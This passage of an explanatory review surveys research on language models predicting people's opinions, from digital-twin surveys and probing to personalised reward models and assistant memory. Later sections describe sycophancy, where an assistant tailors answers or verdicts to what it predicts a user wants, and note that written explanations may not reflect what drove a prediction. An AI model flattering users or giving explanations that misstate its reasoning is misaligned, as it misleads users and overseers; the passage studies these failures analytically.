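All four routes lead to the same prediction here. The word "God" appears in both a belief the person rejects and the target question, agnostics tend to doubt that creation requires a God, people who prefer logic to faith usually share that doubt, and someone who values logic has a reason to want another explanation. The model mentions the preference for logic in its written reasoning, but may not have relied on that preference to make the prediction.

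### Whether reasoning makes predictions more accurate

Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions*, developed a method called chain-of-opinion, which requires the model to reason from values. It draws on a theory from environmental psychology in which values shape beliefs, beliefs shape norms (a sense of what one ought to do), and norms shape behaviour. The method has four steps:

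1. The model discards demographic facts that seem irrelevant to the question.
2. It ranks the person's known opinions by how useful they are for the prediction.
3. It infers the person's values from the remaining facts and their beliefs and norms from the most useful opinions, and then predicts an answer.
4. It repeats the prediction with 8, 10 and 12 opinions and takes the most common answer.

The researchers tested the method on 5,603 answers from 375 people in OpinionQA. As in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, the known opinions were on the same topic as the target question. The table gives the share of exact matches.

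| Method | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 50.2% | 44.2% |
| Reasoning step by step | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Reasoning through values, beliefs and norms | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| All four steps | 52.7% | 54.4% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not change ChatGPT's accuracy but raised that of Mistral, a smaller model, by eight points. Reasoning explicitly about values added a little over one point for each model. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, all four steps together raised accuracy from 58.0% to 59.4%. The paper's reported improvement of up to 4% is relative, and corresponds to about two percentage points, from 50.6% for the best competing method to 52.7%.

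ChatGPT's ranking of opinions by usefulness had almost nothing in common with a ranking by similarity of wording. Yet using ChatGPT's ranking raised its accuracy by less than one point, so the opinions that seem most relevant to a reader may not be much better for prediction than those that are merely worded similarly.

Reasoning does not help much when the model knows only demographics. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models could predict 100 people's answers to 16 questions on gender, politics and religion from the international World Values Survey, given only their demographic profiles. GPT-4o mini matched 40% of the answers on gender and 41% of those on politics, whether or not it reasoned first. With reasoning, Llama 4 improved from 33% to 42% on gender but fell from 35% to 32% on politics.

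Yu and colleagues also tested their own method, ClaimSim. For each demographic trait, the model writes five claims that someone with that trait might make about the question. It summarises where the claims agree and conflict, then uses the summaries to predict the person's answer. ClaimSim made the predicted answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy stayed at 41% on politics and fell to 30% on gender.

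Examples from the ClaimSim study show how a model can give a good reason for a wrong answer. A man born in the 1970s, with a mid-level education, agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Reasoning step by step, the model predicted that he would strongly disagree, on the grounds that he valued education equally for both despite the norms he grew up with. With ClaimSim, the model produced a claim in favour of boys, based on his sex, but still predicted that he would disagree. For half of the questions in the study, the claims supported only one side whatever the person's demographics.

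Yu and colleagues tested models that are now old, none of which had been specifically trained to reason. Models with that training may gain more from reasoning, but it can't supply missing information about the person.

### Whether the explanation caused the prediction

An explanation can be plausible without being the cause of the prediction. A language model learns to write explanations from human text, so it can produce a convincing reason for almost any answer. It may already favour an answer before it starts writing the explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) provides indirect evidence of this from forecasts of events. The researchers used a model's internal distribution of possible answers to sort questions, which cut the generated text by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy. This suggests that much of the written reasoning was unnecessary for the forecast.

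Some written reasoning contains useful information. In Liu and colleagues' study, models first summarised the person in words, for example as sensitive and prone to worry, and then predicted the person's answers. When the researchers gave a model only this summary, it predicted nearly as well as with the original 20 answers, and it did best with both. A summary can therefore influence a prediction, but this result doesn't establish whether the summaries influenced the original predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causes would require intervening in the process.

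The simplest intervention is to change the known opinions and see how the prediction changes. In the example of the agnostic user, a researcher could delete the statement about logic and faith. If the model remained just as confident, that statement was probably not essential, even though it appears in the explanation. The researcher could also change "agnostic" to "Baptist" and leave the four beliefs alone. A large change in the prediction would suggest that the model relied more on the religious label than the explanation indicates. To test whether the model relies on wording, the researcher could add a statement that mentions God but reveals nothing about the user's faith.

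Such tests need controls. If two opinions carry the same information, deleting either one may not change the prediction even though the model uses both, so the researcher should also delete them together. Irrelevant information can also change predictions. When Do and colleagues added one irrelevant demographic fact to prompts about guns, about 30% of ChatGPT's predictions changed. Across many users, deleting an important opinion should therefore change predictions clearly more than deleting an irrelevant one.

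Malone and colleagues removed either all of a person's beliefs or all of their demographics. Their results show that each kind of information matters on average, but not which belief produced a given prediction. *Beyond Demographics* comes closer to showing this because it swapped one belief at a time. Neither study tested whether the model's written reasons matched the effects of these changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write arguments, they also left this question open, because they rewarded the arguments for quality, not for describing what had led to the prediction.

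Suppose an assistant tells a user that it expects them to oppose the apartment law because they care about local control, and the user replies that they don't care about it. If local control played no part in the prediction, the user's correction may leave the mistaken prediction unchanged.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last of these lists into probabilities for the next token. In probing, researchers train a small separate program to predict something from the activations, without changing the model.

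Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, used prompts that named one of 22 demographic groups and asked a survey question. They used probes to predict the group's answers from the model's internal activations. These predictions were 52% to 66% better aligned with the real answers than the model's own outputs. The improvement was nearly as large as that from fine-tuning and took about one three-hundredth of the computation. Information about the group's answers emerged in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the gap between the probes and the outputs to the unembedding, the step that converts the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token.

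Papernotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a summary of the study, explains that a probe multiplies the activations x by a list of learned weights θₖ for each answer option k:

p(option k) = exp(θₖ · x) / [exp(θ₁ · x) + exp(θ₂ · x) + …]

The 52% and 66% are reductions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the training penalty in SubPOP. A 66% reduction would lower a divergence of 0.30 to about 0.10, but it would not mean that 66% more answers were correct.

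The probes have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained them on real survey answers to other questions and did not do the same for the model's outputs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting biases in those outputs, such as Llama-2's tendency to choose one answer letter. But the probes can predict differences between groups on questions outside their training data only if the activations contain relevant information.

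A model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a probe that identified with 97.4% accuracy whether a question was answerable, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Similarly, a model could hold information about a user's values that has no effect on its prediction.

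*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to predict US lawmakers' ideology could also predict the slant of news outlets, which suggests that models represent a general left–right scale and not just facts about particular politicians. But Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that measuring political opinion on a single scale can confuse different concepts. For instance, a probe for conservatism might partly detect religiousness and so misjudge a secular conservative.

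Changing the model's activations is a better test of what it uses. Jahanparast and colleagues identified internal features that respond to particular demographic groups, and altering these features moved the model's answers closer to those of one group or another. This is good evidence that the model relies on group stereotypes, at least when the prompt names the group. It is weaker evidence about how the model treats a user who has mentioned only guns and religion.

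*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied how a user's stated opinion leads models to give a wrong answer that the user has endorsed. A small set of attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another, carried the user's opinion, though in two of the models it was spread across more heads. Intervening on these heads substantially reduced this kind of agreement. The user had stated an opinion on the same question the model then answered, so the experiments did not test whether models extrapolate from stated opinions to unstated ones. To test that, researchers could alter the heads that carry a user's opinion on guns and measure whether the model's prediction of the user's opinion on zoning changes.

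## Errors about groups and about new events

A model that sorts people into groups and gives each person the group's typical answer should make the groups look more uniform than they are. It should also do poorly on questions about events after its training, because its training text contains no typical answers to them. A September 2026 Pew Research Center study provides evidence on both points by comparing the answers of digital twins with those of the real people they represent.

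### Pew's digital twins

The researchers made twins of members of the American Trends Panel and gave them three surveys that the members had just taken.

| Survey (2026) | Twins | Some of the topics | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6,700 | Trump administration, immigration officers, data centres | 11.3 |
| March | 3,398 | International relations, factual knowledge | 14.7 |
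| April | 4,981 | Presidential approval, Iran, sleep | 11.2 |

According to Pew Research Center, each prompt contained the member's demographic details, party, ideology and recent votes, along with 71 of their answers from a 2025 survey. The questions ranged from whether most people can be trusted to whether the government should consider cutting future Social Security benefits. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, added a short "expert reflection" describing patterns the person had not stated. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, then answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. The twins therefore resemble an assistant that already has a good deal of information about a user's politics.

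Pew Research Center found an average error of 12 points across all three surveys, but the error was larger for some groups: 16.1 points for Republicans, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 13.6 for Democrats. (Each party includes independents who lean toward it.) Both parties' errors exceed the overall figure because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the parties are combined. For example, 86% of the Democratic twins said it is bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more, compared with 45% of real Democrats. The figure for the Republican twins was too low, at 9% compared with 14% of real Republicans.

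Some errors look like stereotypes. In the twins' responses, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% in real adults' responses. For everyone else, the figures were close, at 22% for the twins and 25% for real adults. The twins' responses also overstated the share of Hispanic adults who think it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, at 72% rather than 32%.

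### Opinions about new events

New events are the strictest test of predicting opinions on unseen topics. The April survey asked about the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The January survey asked about immigration officers, whose masks had become controversial that winter. The table shows the percentage of each party holding each view, using figures published by Pew Research Center.

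| View | Republicans | Their twins | Democrats | Their twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 67 | 93 | 9 | 9 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 65 | 94 | 19 | 10 |
| Conflict will make Iranians worse off | 17 | 13 | 56 | 94 |
| Officers may cover their faces | 67 | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| People may film officers | 60 | 72 | 88 | 99 |

The twins overstated the gap between the parties on the Iran strikes, which was 84 points among the twins and 58 among real people. On masks, their gap was too small, at 34 points instead of 56, because the model greatly underestimated Republican support. On filming officers, the gap was almost exactly right, but the figures for both parties were 11 or 12 points too high. No single correction would fix all three errors. For example, if an assistant toned down its predictions about Republicans, it would be more accurate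 on the strikes but even further off on masks.

Converse's account of belief systems suggests one reason such questions are hard. If people learn from politicians which opinions go together, a model can't learn how a new issue fits in until politicians have taken sides and someone has written about it.

The twins also missed the fall in President Trump's approval, which stayed at 46% among the twins. Nearly all of the error came from Republicans. Their real approval was 72% in January and 69% in April, while their twins' approval was 88% in both months. The 71 extra answers were from 2025, so they could not reflect a decline in 2026.

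New events explain only part of the errors. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed over the years.

The errors also depended on the model. When Pew's researchers repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1 instead of Opus 4.6, the average error rose from about 11 points to 13. Pew Research Center reports that the two models did well on almost entirely different questions. For example, 74% of Republicans had a favourable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Opus 4.6 predicted 85%, while GPT-5.1 predicted that 63% would view him unfavourably. The lists in Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) imply that GPT-5.1 came within five points on masked officers, a question Opus 4.6 got wrong by 21. Someone with only one model's answers would have had no obvious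 way to tell which to trust.

### Flattening

Flattening means that predicted answers vary less within a group than real ones. In the Pew study, 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, while the real respondents used every option on every question. When asked how often they have trouble falling asleep, 77% of the twins chose "some days", compared with 36% of the real respondents. The share of twins who said they sleep ten hours or more, or four hours or less, rounded to 0%.

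Researchers had noticed the problem in much older models. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl describe one study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024), which gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a range of personas and compared its answers with those of the corresponding social and political groups. The model's answers varied less than people's and differed significantly in several other ways. Suchecki and Florès (2026) report in *Answering the persona, not the person* that the model's answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and the time of the test.

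When a model understates how much people's opinions vary, its simulated answers can cluster at the extremes as well as in the middle. The models in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. Opus 4.6 also tended to choose options such as "somewhat". But GPT-5.1 tended to choose the extremes, and all of its twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real Americans.

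Part of the cause may be the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier evidence that models with this training do best when most people agree, while base models do best when opinion is divided. A base model learns to reproduce the variety of human text, whereas assistant training concentrates probability on the highest-scoring response. Some flattening also comes from aiming for accuracy on individuals, which is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer.

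Newer models don't necessarily flatten less. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, party and ideology, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of that of people's real answers. The much older GPT-4o showed little flattening in the same test. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the figure for Opus 5.5 to 87%.

### Over-coherence

The people a model simulates can also be far more ideologically consistent than real people, even when the answers to each question have a realistic spread. Researchers call this over-coherence or excess constraint, after "constraint", Converse's term for how well one opinion predicts another.

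*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured the problem with three recent models. Each model received people's demographic details, party and ideology, and answered 14 questions about climate change, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table compares the simulated answers with those of real respondents, whose value on every measure is 1.

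| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The simulated public resembles Converse's candidates for Congress more than his voters. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model much newer than those in the Pew study, was the furthest from real people on every measure. However, it answered all 14 questions at once with little reasoning, while the other two answered each question separately. Seeing the questions together may have made its answers more consistent.

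Over-coherence matters for extrapolation because it makes a model too confident. Suppose that two yes-or-no opinions each divide the public evenly and have a correlation of 0.1. Someone who knows a person's answer to one question can guess their answer to the other correctly 55% of the time. If a model's simulated people show a correlation 4.65 times as strong, the same guess is right for 73% of them. An assistant that estimated its accuracy from these simulated people would rely too much on a guess that is only slightly better than chance for real people.

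A simple remedy is to make the answers more random, either by telling the model that real people hold mixed views or by raising its "temperature", a setting that gives less likely answers a greater chance. This weakens the correlations, but it also makes each simulated person contradict themselves. With Qwen, the best versions of the usual remedies produced answers only 33% to 59% as stable as those of people who retook the same survey ten days later.

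Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person lasting peculiarities. They tell the model how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to that person, and on which subjects the person is more liberal or conservative than others with the same politics. People who pay little attention to politics deviate more often, as Converse would have expected. The researchers then adjust the answers to match published totals for each party. Among methods compared at the same level of stability, theirs came closest to the real correlations in all six combinations of two models and three surveys, but it was still less accurate than a second sample of real people.

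Adding randomly drawn peculiarities improves the simulated population but reveals nothing about its individual members. An assistant that used this method on a real user might treat them as unusually liberal on housing without any evidence. Real information about the person is more useful. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two survey answers was 0.36 in simulations based on demographics, 0.21 in simulations based on interviews and survey answers, and 0.12 among the participants themselves. The richer data removed about 60% of the excess correlation.

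### People with no simulated counterpart

A conservative who opposes gun restrictions but wants more apartment blocks could be missing from a simulated population even if the totals for both issues are right. Kumagae and Kaneko designed the respondent coverage gap, the ratio behind their results on whole sets of answers, to detect such cases:

coverage gap = D(real people to nearest simulated person) / D(real people to nearest other real person)

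The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. It ranges from 0 if they agree on everything to 1 if they are as far apart as possible on every question. D is the distance within which 95% of the nearest matches fall. If D is 0.30 for simulated matches and 0.25 for real ones, the coverage gap is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2.

Some measures of correlation can't detect such cases. One compares how average answers to different questions vary together across demographic groups. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members doesn't change this measure, even though each resulting set of answers comes from many different people. Answers drawn independently for each question scored 0.994 on it, compared with 0.995 when one half of the real respondents was compared with the other, but the independent draws had a coverage gap of 1.16.

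The language models did even worse than independent draws, partly because their totals were wrong. When the researchers corrected the totals within each demographic group, the models' coverage gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on one survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the other. These gaps were slightly smaller than those of independent draws, but still clearly larger than those of the statistical model that reproduced the links between pairs of questions.

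The researchers also reversed the measure to find how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one. Three of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, produced people who were closer to real respondents than real respondents were to one another. These models produced mostly typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, the other three, including GPT-5.4-nano, produced people unlike anyone in the sample.

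Simulating more people narrows the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had coverage gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00. If simulated people were used in place of voters, many citizens with unusual combinations of views would have no simulated person with similar views, however large the simulation.

### How good totals can hide poor predictions of individuals

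Suchecki and Florès suggest why the same method can predict groups fairly well and individuals badly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions for each of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, based on a profile that included the person's country and personal values. They also estimated the typical answer of real people with each profile.

| Correlation with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Real person |
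|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| That person's own answer | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |

The models' answers were closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for each profile. The profiles explained only 19% of the variation in real answers, because people with the same profile often disagree. Even a perfect estimate of the typical answer would have a correlation of only 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with what individuals said. Gemini's correlation with the typical answer was 0.59. If its answers contained no other information about individuals, their correlation with what individuals said would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, which is close to the 0.28 it achieved.

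When researchers average over a group, individual departures from the typical answer cancel out, so a model that ignores them can still get the average right. Those departures are most of what a model has to predict for one person. This may also help explain why the digital twins of Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with real people. A model can also get the group average wrong if it misjudges the typical answer, as it did for Republicans and masked officers.

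Running a model repeatedly on the same profile does not restore the missing individual variation, because its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's do around their typical answers. The models also relied on a few facts at a time. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from the profiles, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions, so a model can keep giving confident answers after losing its best evidence.

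### Predicting groups when the national result is known

The most encouraging results come from an easier task. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, asked models how the answers of particular groups, such as an age band or a region, differ from the national result. The models received the national result in the prompt. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real ones:

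error = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p is the real share choosing each option and q is the predicted share. On 1,000 group results for new questions, Claude Opus 5 misplaced 3.7% of the answers and Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3%.

Much of this accuracy came from the national result. On a separate set of 2,145 group results from more recent surveys, the Claude models misplaced between 3.7% and 3.9% of answers, while simply assuming that every group matched the country misplaced 5.1%. Adding the group's last known difference from the national figure reduced this to about 4.1%. The models had still learned something about groups. On opinion surveys, they predicted whether a group would be above or below the national figure correctly in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 77% for a statistical model. (An answer left at the national figure counted as half right.)

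The "new" questions are those whose wording did not appear in the training data of Imam's own model, which the study was designed to test. The Claude models' training data may have included some of the questions or results. Claude beat Imam's model on the new questions, and Imam had no commercial reason to favour Claude, since he founded a company that sells a product based on his own model.

These errors can't be compared directly with Pew's 12-point error, because Pew's national result had to come from the twins' answers. Pew's researchers acknowledge that asking a model for the percentages usually works better, but they used twins to see where and how the simulated answers went wrong.

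The models Pew tested are no longer the strongest, and its researchers accept that newer ones could make smaller errors. The later studies don't settle whether newer models make smaller errors on new events. Park et al. and Bang et al. used surveys from 2024 or earlier, and 85% of the rows in Imam's most recent data repeated questions from previous years. Asking a current model the Iran questions would no longer test how well it predicts opinions about a new event if its training text includes what people said about the strikes.

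### Correcting predictions with real answers

Researchers can also use predictions without trusting them. In the method that Wei and Zhu tested, a model predicts answers for a very large file of people whose demographic details are known, and for a smaller group who have taken the survey. The survey then reveals how far off the predictions are:

corrected average = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

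Suppose the predictions put approval of the president at 46% in both groups, but only 34% of the people surveyed approve. The correction is −12 points, so the final estimate is 34%. The model's bias does not carry over into this estimate, because real people's answers determine its level. The predictions can make the estimate more precise. If they explain a share R² of the variation in real answers, and the file is very large, a survey of n people becomes roughly as precise as one of n / (1 − R²). With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 1,111 would be without the predictions.

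The actual gains from language models were smaller, for both health and opinion questions. Across 46 health questions, the best language model gave the same benefit as about 2.6% more interviews, compared with 12.2% for statistical models trained on earlier surveys. Even when a question is too new for such training, the correction still requires a survey of real people, which researchers would have to begin after a sudden event before they could correct anything.

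A correction that works for the whole country can fail for groups within it. The twins overestimated approval of the Iran strikes by 12 points overall, but by 26 among Republicans and not at all among Democrats. Subtracting 12 points from each group's estimate would leave Republicans at 81%, when the real figure was 67%, and put Democrats at an impossible −3%. Researchers therefore have to measure the error separately in each group they study, which requires enough real answers from each.

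Even a perfect correction for Republicans would not identify which twins were wrong. An assistant might learn from a survey that it overestimates Republican support for the strikes by 26 points, and become less confident in its guess about a Republican user. It would still have to ask that user whether they approve, since a third of Republicans don't.

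## How predicted opinions enter an assistant's training and answers

An assistant can't ask a user in advance about everything they might bring up, and people rate very few of the answers they receive. PRISM, a public dataset, contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, but even its more active participants had only about seven conversations each. To suit one of these people, an assistant has to predict from a handful of ratings which answers they would prefer on subjects they have never raised. This is opinion extrapolation again, applied to the user's opinion of an answer.

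Developers can incorporate predicted opinions into an assistant by training a personalised reward model, then using its scores to train the assistant or to choose among several draft answers. They can also store what a user has said and add it to the prompt.

### Turning choices into rewards

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives each answer a numerical reward r and assumes that the choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

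P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula allows for people who sometimes choose carelessly, but it assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the example of one group of users who like detailed answers and another who like concise ones. A single reward model trained on both groups rates the two kinds of answer equally and serves neither group. If one group is larger, the model learns only that group's preference.

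Their remedy is to make the reward depend on the user as well as the answer:

P(A preferred to B | z) = exp(r(A, z)) / [exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z))]

Here the user vector z is a list of numbers that represents the user. It plays the same role as the position θ in a latent-factor model, and a few choices can narrow it down in the same way.

Suppose z consists of two weights that add up to one, the first for how strongly an answer stresses individual freedom and the second for how strongly it stresses the interests of the community. Half of all users have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.9. On a question about gun laws, answer A scores 2 for freedom and 0 for community, while answer B scores 0 for freedom and 2 for community. For a user of the first type, A's reward is 1.8 and B's is 0.2, so they choose A 83% of the time. A user of the second type chooses A 17% of the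 time. If a new user chooses answers like A three times, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are the first type from 50% to 99%.

The reward model then applies the same weights to answers about the apartment law and gives a higher score to the one that stresses an owner's freedom to build. But someone who prioritises freedom on guns may care more about the neighbourhood when it comes to housing. In that case the weights would be wrong for housing, and more ratings of answers about guns would increase the model's confidence in those weights without correcting them.

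### Three ways to learn a user's preferences

In variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, developers train two networks together. An encoder reads several of a user's choices and produces a probability distribution over z, written q. The reward model then scores answers using a z drawn from that distribution. Training maximises:

average log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z | known choices) ‖ p(z))

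The first term rises as the model predicts choices better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(z), the starting distribution for all users. It keeps the encoder's estimate for a user close to p(z) unless the user's choices justify a larger shift.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language models with simulated users. In a test with two users, one always preferred the more helpful answer and the other always preferred the more honest one. A standard reward model predicted 50% of their choices correctly, and the personalised model predicted 75%. With four users, each of whom cared about a different quality, the figures were 53% and 61%. The tests excluded pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, so the standard model had little chance of doing better than guessing.

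Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do without the encoder. They use everyone's choices to learn a small set of shared rewards, R₁ to R_B, and describe each user by weights like those in the gun example:

r(A, user) = w₁R₁(A) + w₂R₂(A) + … + w_B R_B(A)

For a new user, the program keeps the shared rewards fixed and searches for the weights that best explain that user's known choices. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of real people in PRISM, using about four known choices per person.

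| Reward model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Trained, same rewards for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

For new people, LoRe was ten points better than a shared reward model after seeing only four choices from each person. Its advantage was much smaller on another set of real people, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 choices from each new person, it predicted 66.7% correctly, compared with 64.3% for the shared model. Later comparisons don't consistently favour LoRe either. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), variational preference learning was the strongest method of this family, and a program that read a profile of the user but no ratings did equally well. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that showing a language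 model a person's past choices improved its predictions on PRISM only from 54% to 57%, even with a 70-billion-parameter model.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's choices directly into the prompt. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, treats each user as a small learning task. During training, the model sees some of one user's choices and predicts another, and repeats this across users until it can adapt well from a few examples. The same model also writes the answers, so the method needs no separate reward model. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

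The researchers trained the model on simulated people and tested it on new people and new questions. An AI judge acting for each simulated person preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 83% of the time, or 90% when the trained model wrote a description first. Variational preference learning reached 67%. Ordinary preference training reached 72%, so much of the gain may come from better answers in general. In a test with 50 real people, participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time.

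These results concern new users more than new topics. Bose and colleagues withheld people and pairs of answers, and Singh and colleagues withheld people and questions, but neither group removed a whole subject, such as housing, from the known choices. Singh and colleagues also left political and value-laden questions out of their main experiments and focused on topics such as travel, where amplifying a user's biases would do little harm.

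Simulated users can hide the problem of new topics. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) relies on three widely used benchmarks built from simulated preferences. One of them, PersonalLLM, creates each user by combining the scores of existing reward models in fixed proportions. A user's weights are therefore the same on every subject, as LoRe assumes, so no user in that dataset could put freedom first on guns and the neighbourhood first on housing.

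Large general-purpose models have not solved the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise the answer that suits a particular user. The best-performing frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

### Memory and chat history

Many assistants use a memory to adapt to users without training on each one. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems work. A language model extracts short statements from a conversation, and the system inserts those that seem relevant to a later question into the prompt. In one of the paper's tests, Mem0, a popular system, added an average of only 47 tokens.

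For the user who asked the apartment question, the memory might include "opposes new gun restrictions" and "wants religion to play a larger part in public life". Like the known opinions in a researcher's prompt, these statements can affect the assistant's answer even if it never writes down a prediction about zoning.

A memory can also contain predictions. If the system shortens the two statements to "conservative", it has extrapolated from them, and in a later conversation the assistant may treat the label as something the user said. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test for a related fault, in which an assistant confirms a memory that is not in its store.

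Ordinary conversations reveal a fair amount about people's politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask one. The students sent 90 messages on average, many of them about coursework and everyday problems. Two models then described each student's political views from these conversations. GPT-4.1 Mini's description was reasonably accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45%. People may be generous when they judge a vague description of themselves, but the models clearly inferred something about the students' politics from conversations that were mostly about other things.

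### Five things a prediction may change

Suppose the user asks what the apartment law would do and whether the city should pass it, and the assistant predicts that the user will oppose it as an intrusion on local control.

The prediction could affect the tone of the answer. For example, the assistant might avoid calling the present rules "exclusionary", which many of their defenders take as an insult. If the user turns out to support the law, they lose almost nothing from the change in wording.

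A predicted opinion could also affect which examples the assistant chooses. To show what the law permits, it might tell one user about a church that wants to build flats for its older members on its own land, and another about a nurse who can't afford to live near the hospital. Both examples can explain the rule equally well. A wrong guess makes the example less interesting, and a user who notices the pattern may find it patronising.

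The order of the considerations matters more. The assistant could begin with who would lose the power to decide and leave rents until later. A user who cares about local control could then find what they are looking for more easily, but many people stop reading early. If the assistant leaves out rents, the user may never learn why anyone supports the law. Jain and colleagues call excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint "perspective sycophancy", and point out that an answer can adopt the user's perspective without endorsing any of their beliefs.

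Factual claims should not depend on the prediction. Suppose the best studies found that similar laws lowered rents slightly. The assistant can explain this finding in different ways to different people, but if it tells a conservative that the effect is doubtful and a progressive that it is large, it has misinformed both.

The verdict is the hardest case, because reasonable people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the law. If the assistant recommends whatever it expects the user to favour, its recommendation contains no information about the law. It could instead explain that the verdict depends on whether the user cares more about property rights or local control. The user can then weigh the two, and the explanation is useful even if the assistant predicted the user's opinion wrongly.

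Today's predictions of a person's opinions may be accurate enough to help an assistant choose an example. More accurate predictions would not help it get facts or verdicts right, because even a perfect prediction of what someone believes is not evidence that the belief is true.

### When predicted approval becomes the goal

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to say what the user is thought to want to hear at the cost of accuracy or candour. It can arise whenever training rewards approval, because people may approve of an answer for its quality or because it agrees with them. In a simple model:

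approval = quality + a × agreement

Suppose a candid answer about the apartment law has quality 2 and agreement −1, while a flattering one has quality 1 and agreement +1. If a is 0.4, the candid answer scores 1.6 and the flattering one 1.4. If a is 0.6, the scores are reversed. An assistant trained to maximise approval would switch from the candid answer to the flattering one once a passed 0.5.

A reward model with no information about the user cannot easily reward agreement on a divisive issue, because an answer that pleases one side annoys the other. A personalised reward model can learn which answer will please each user, so better opinion prediction makes flattery easier unless developers find a way to reward quality separately.

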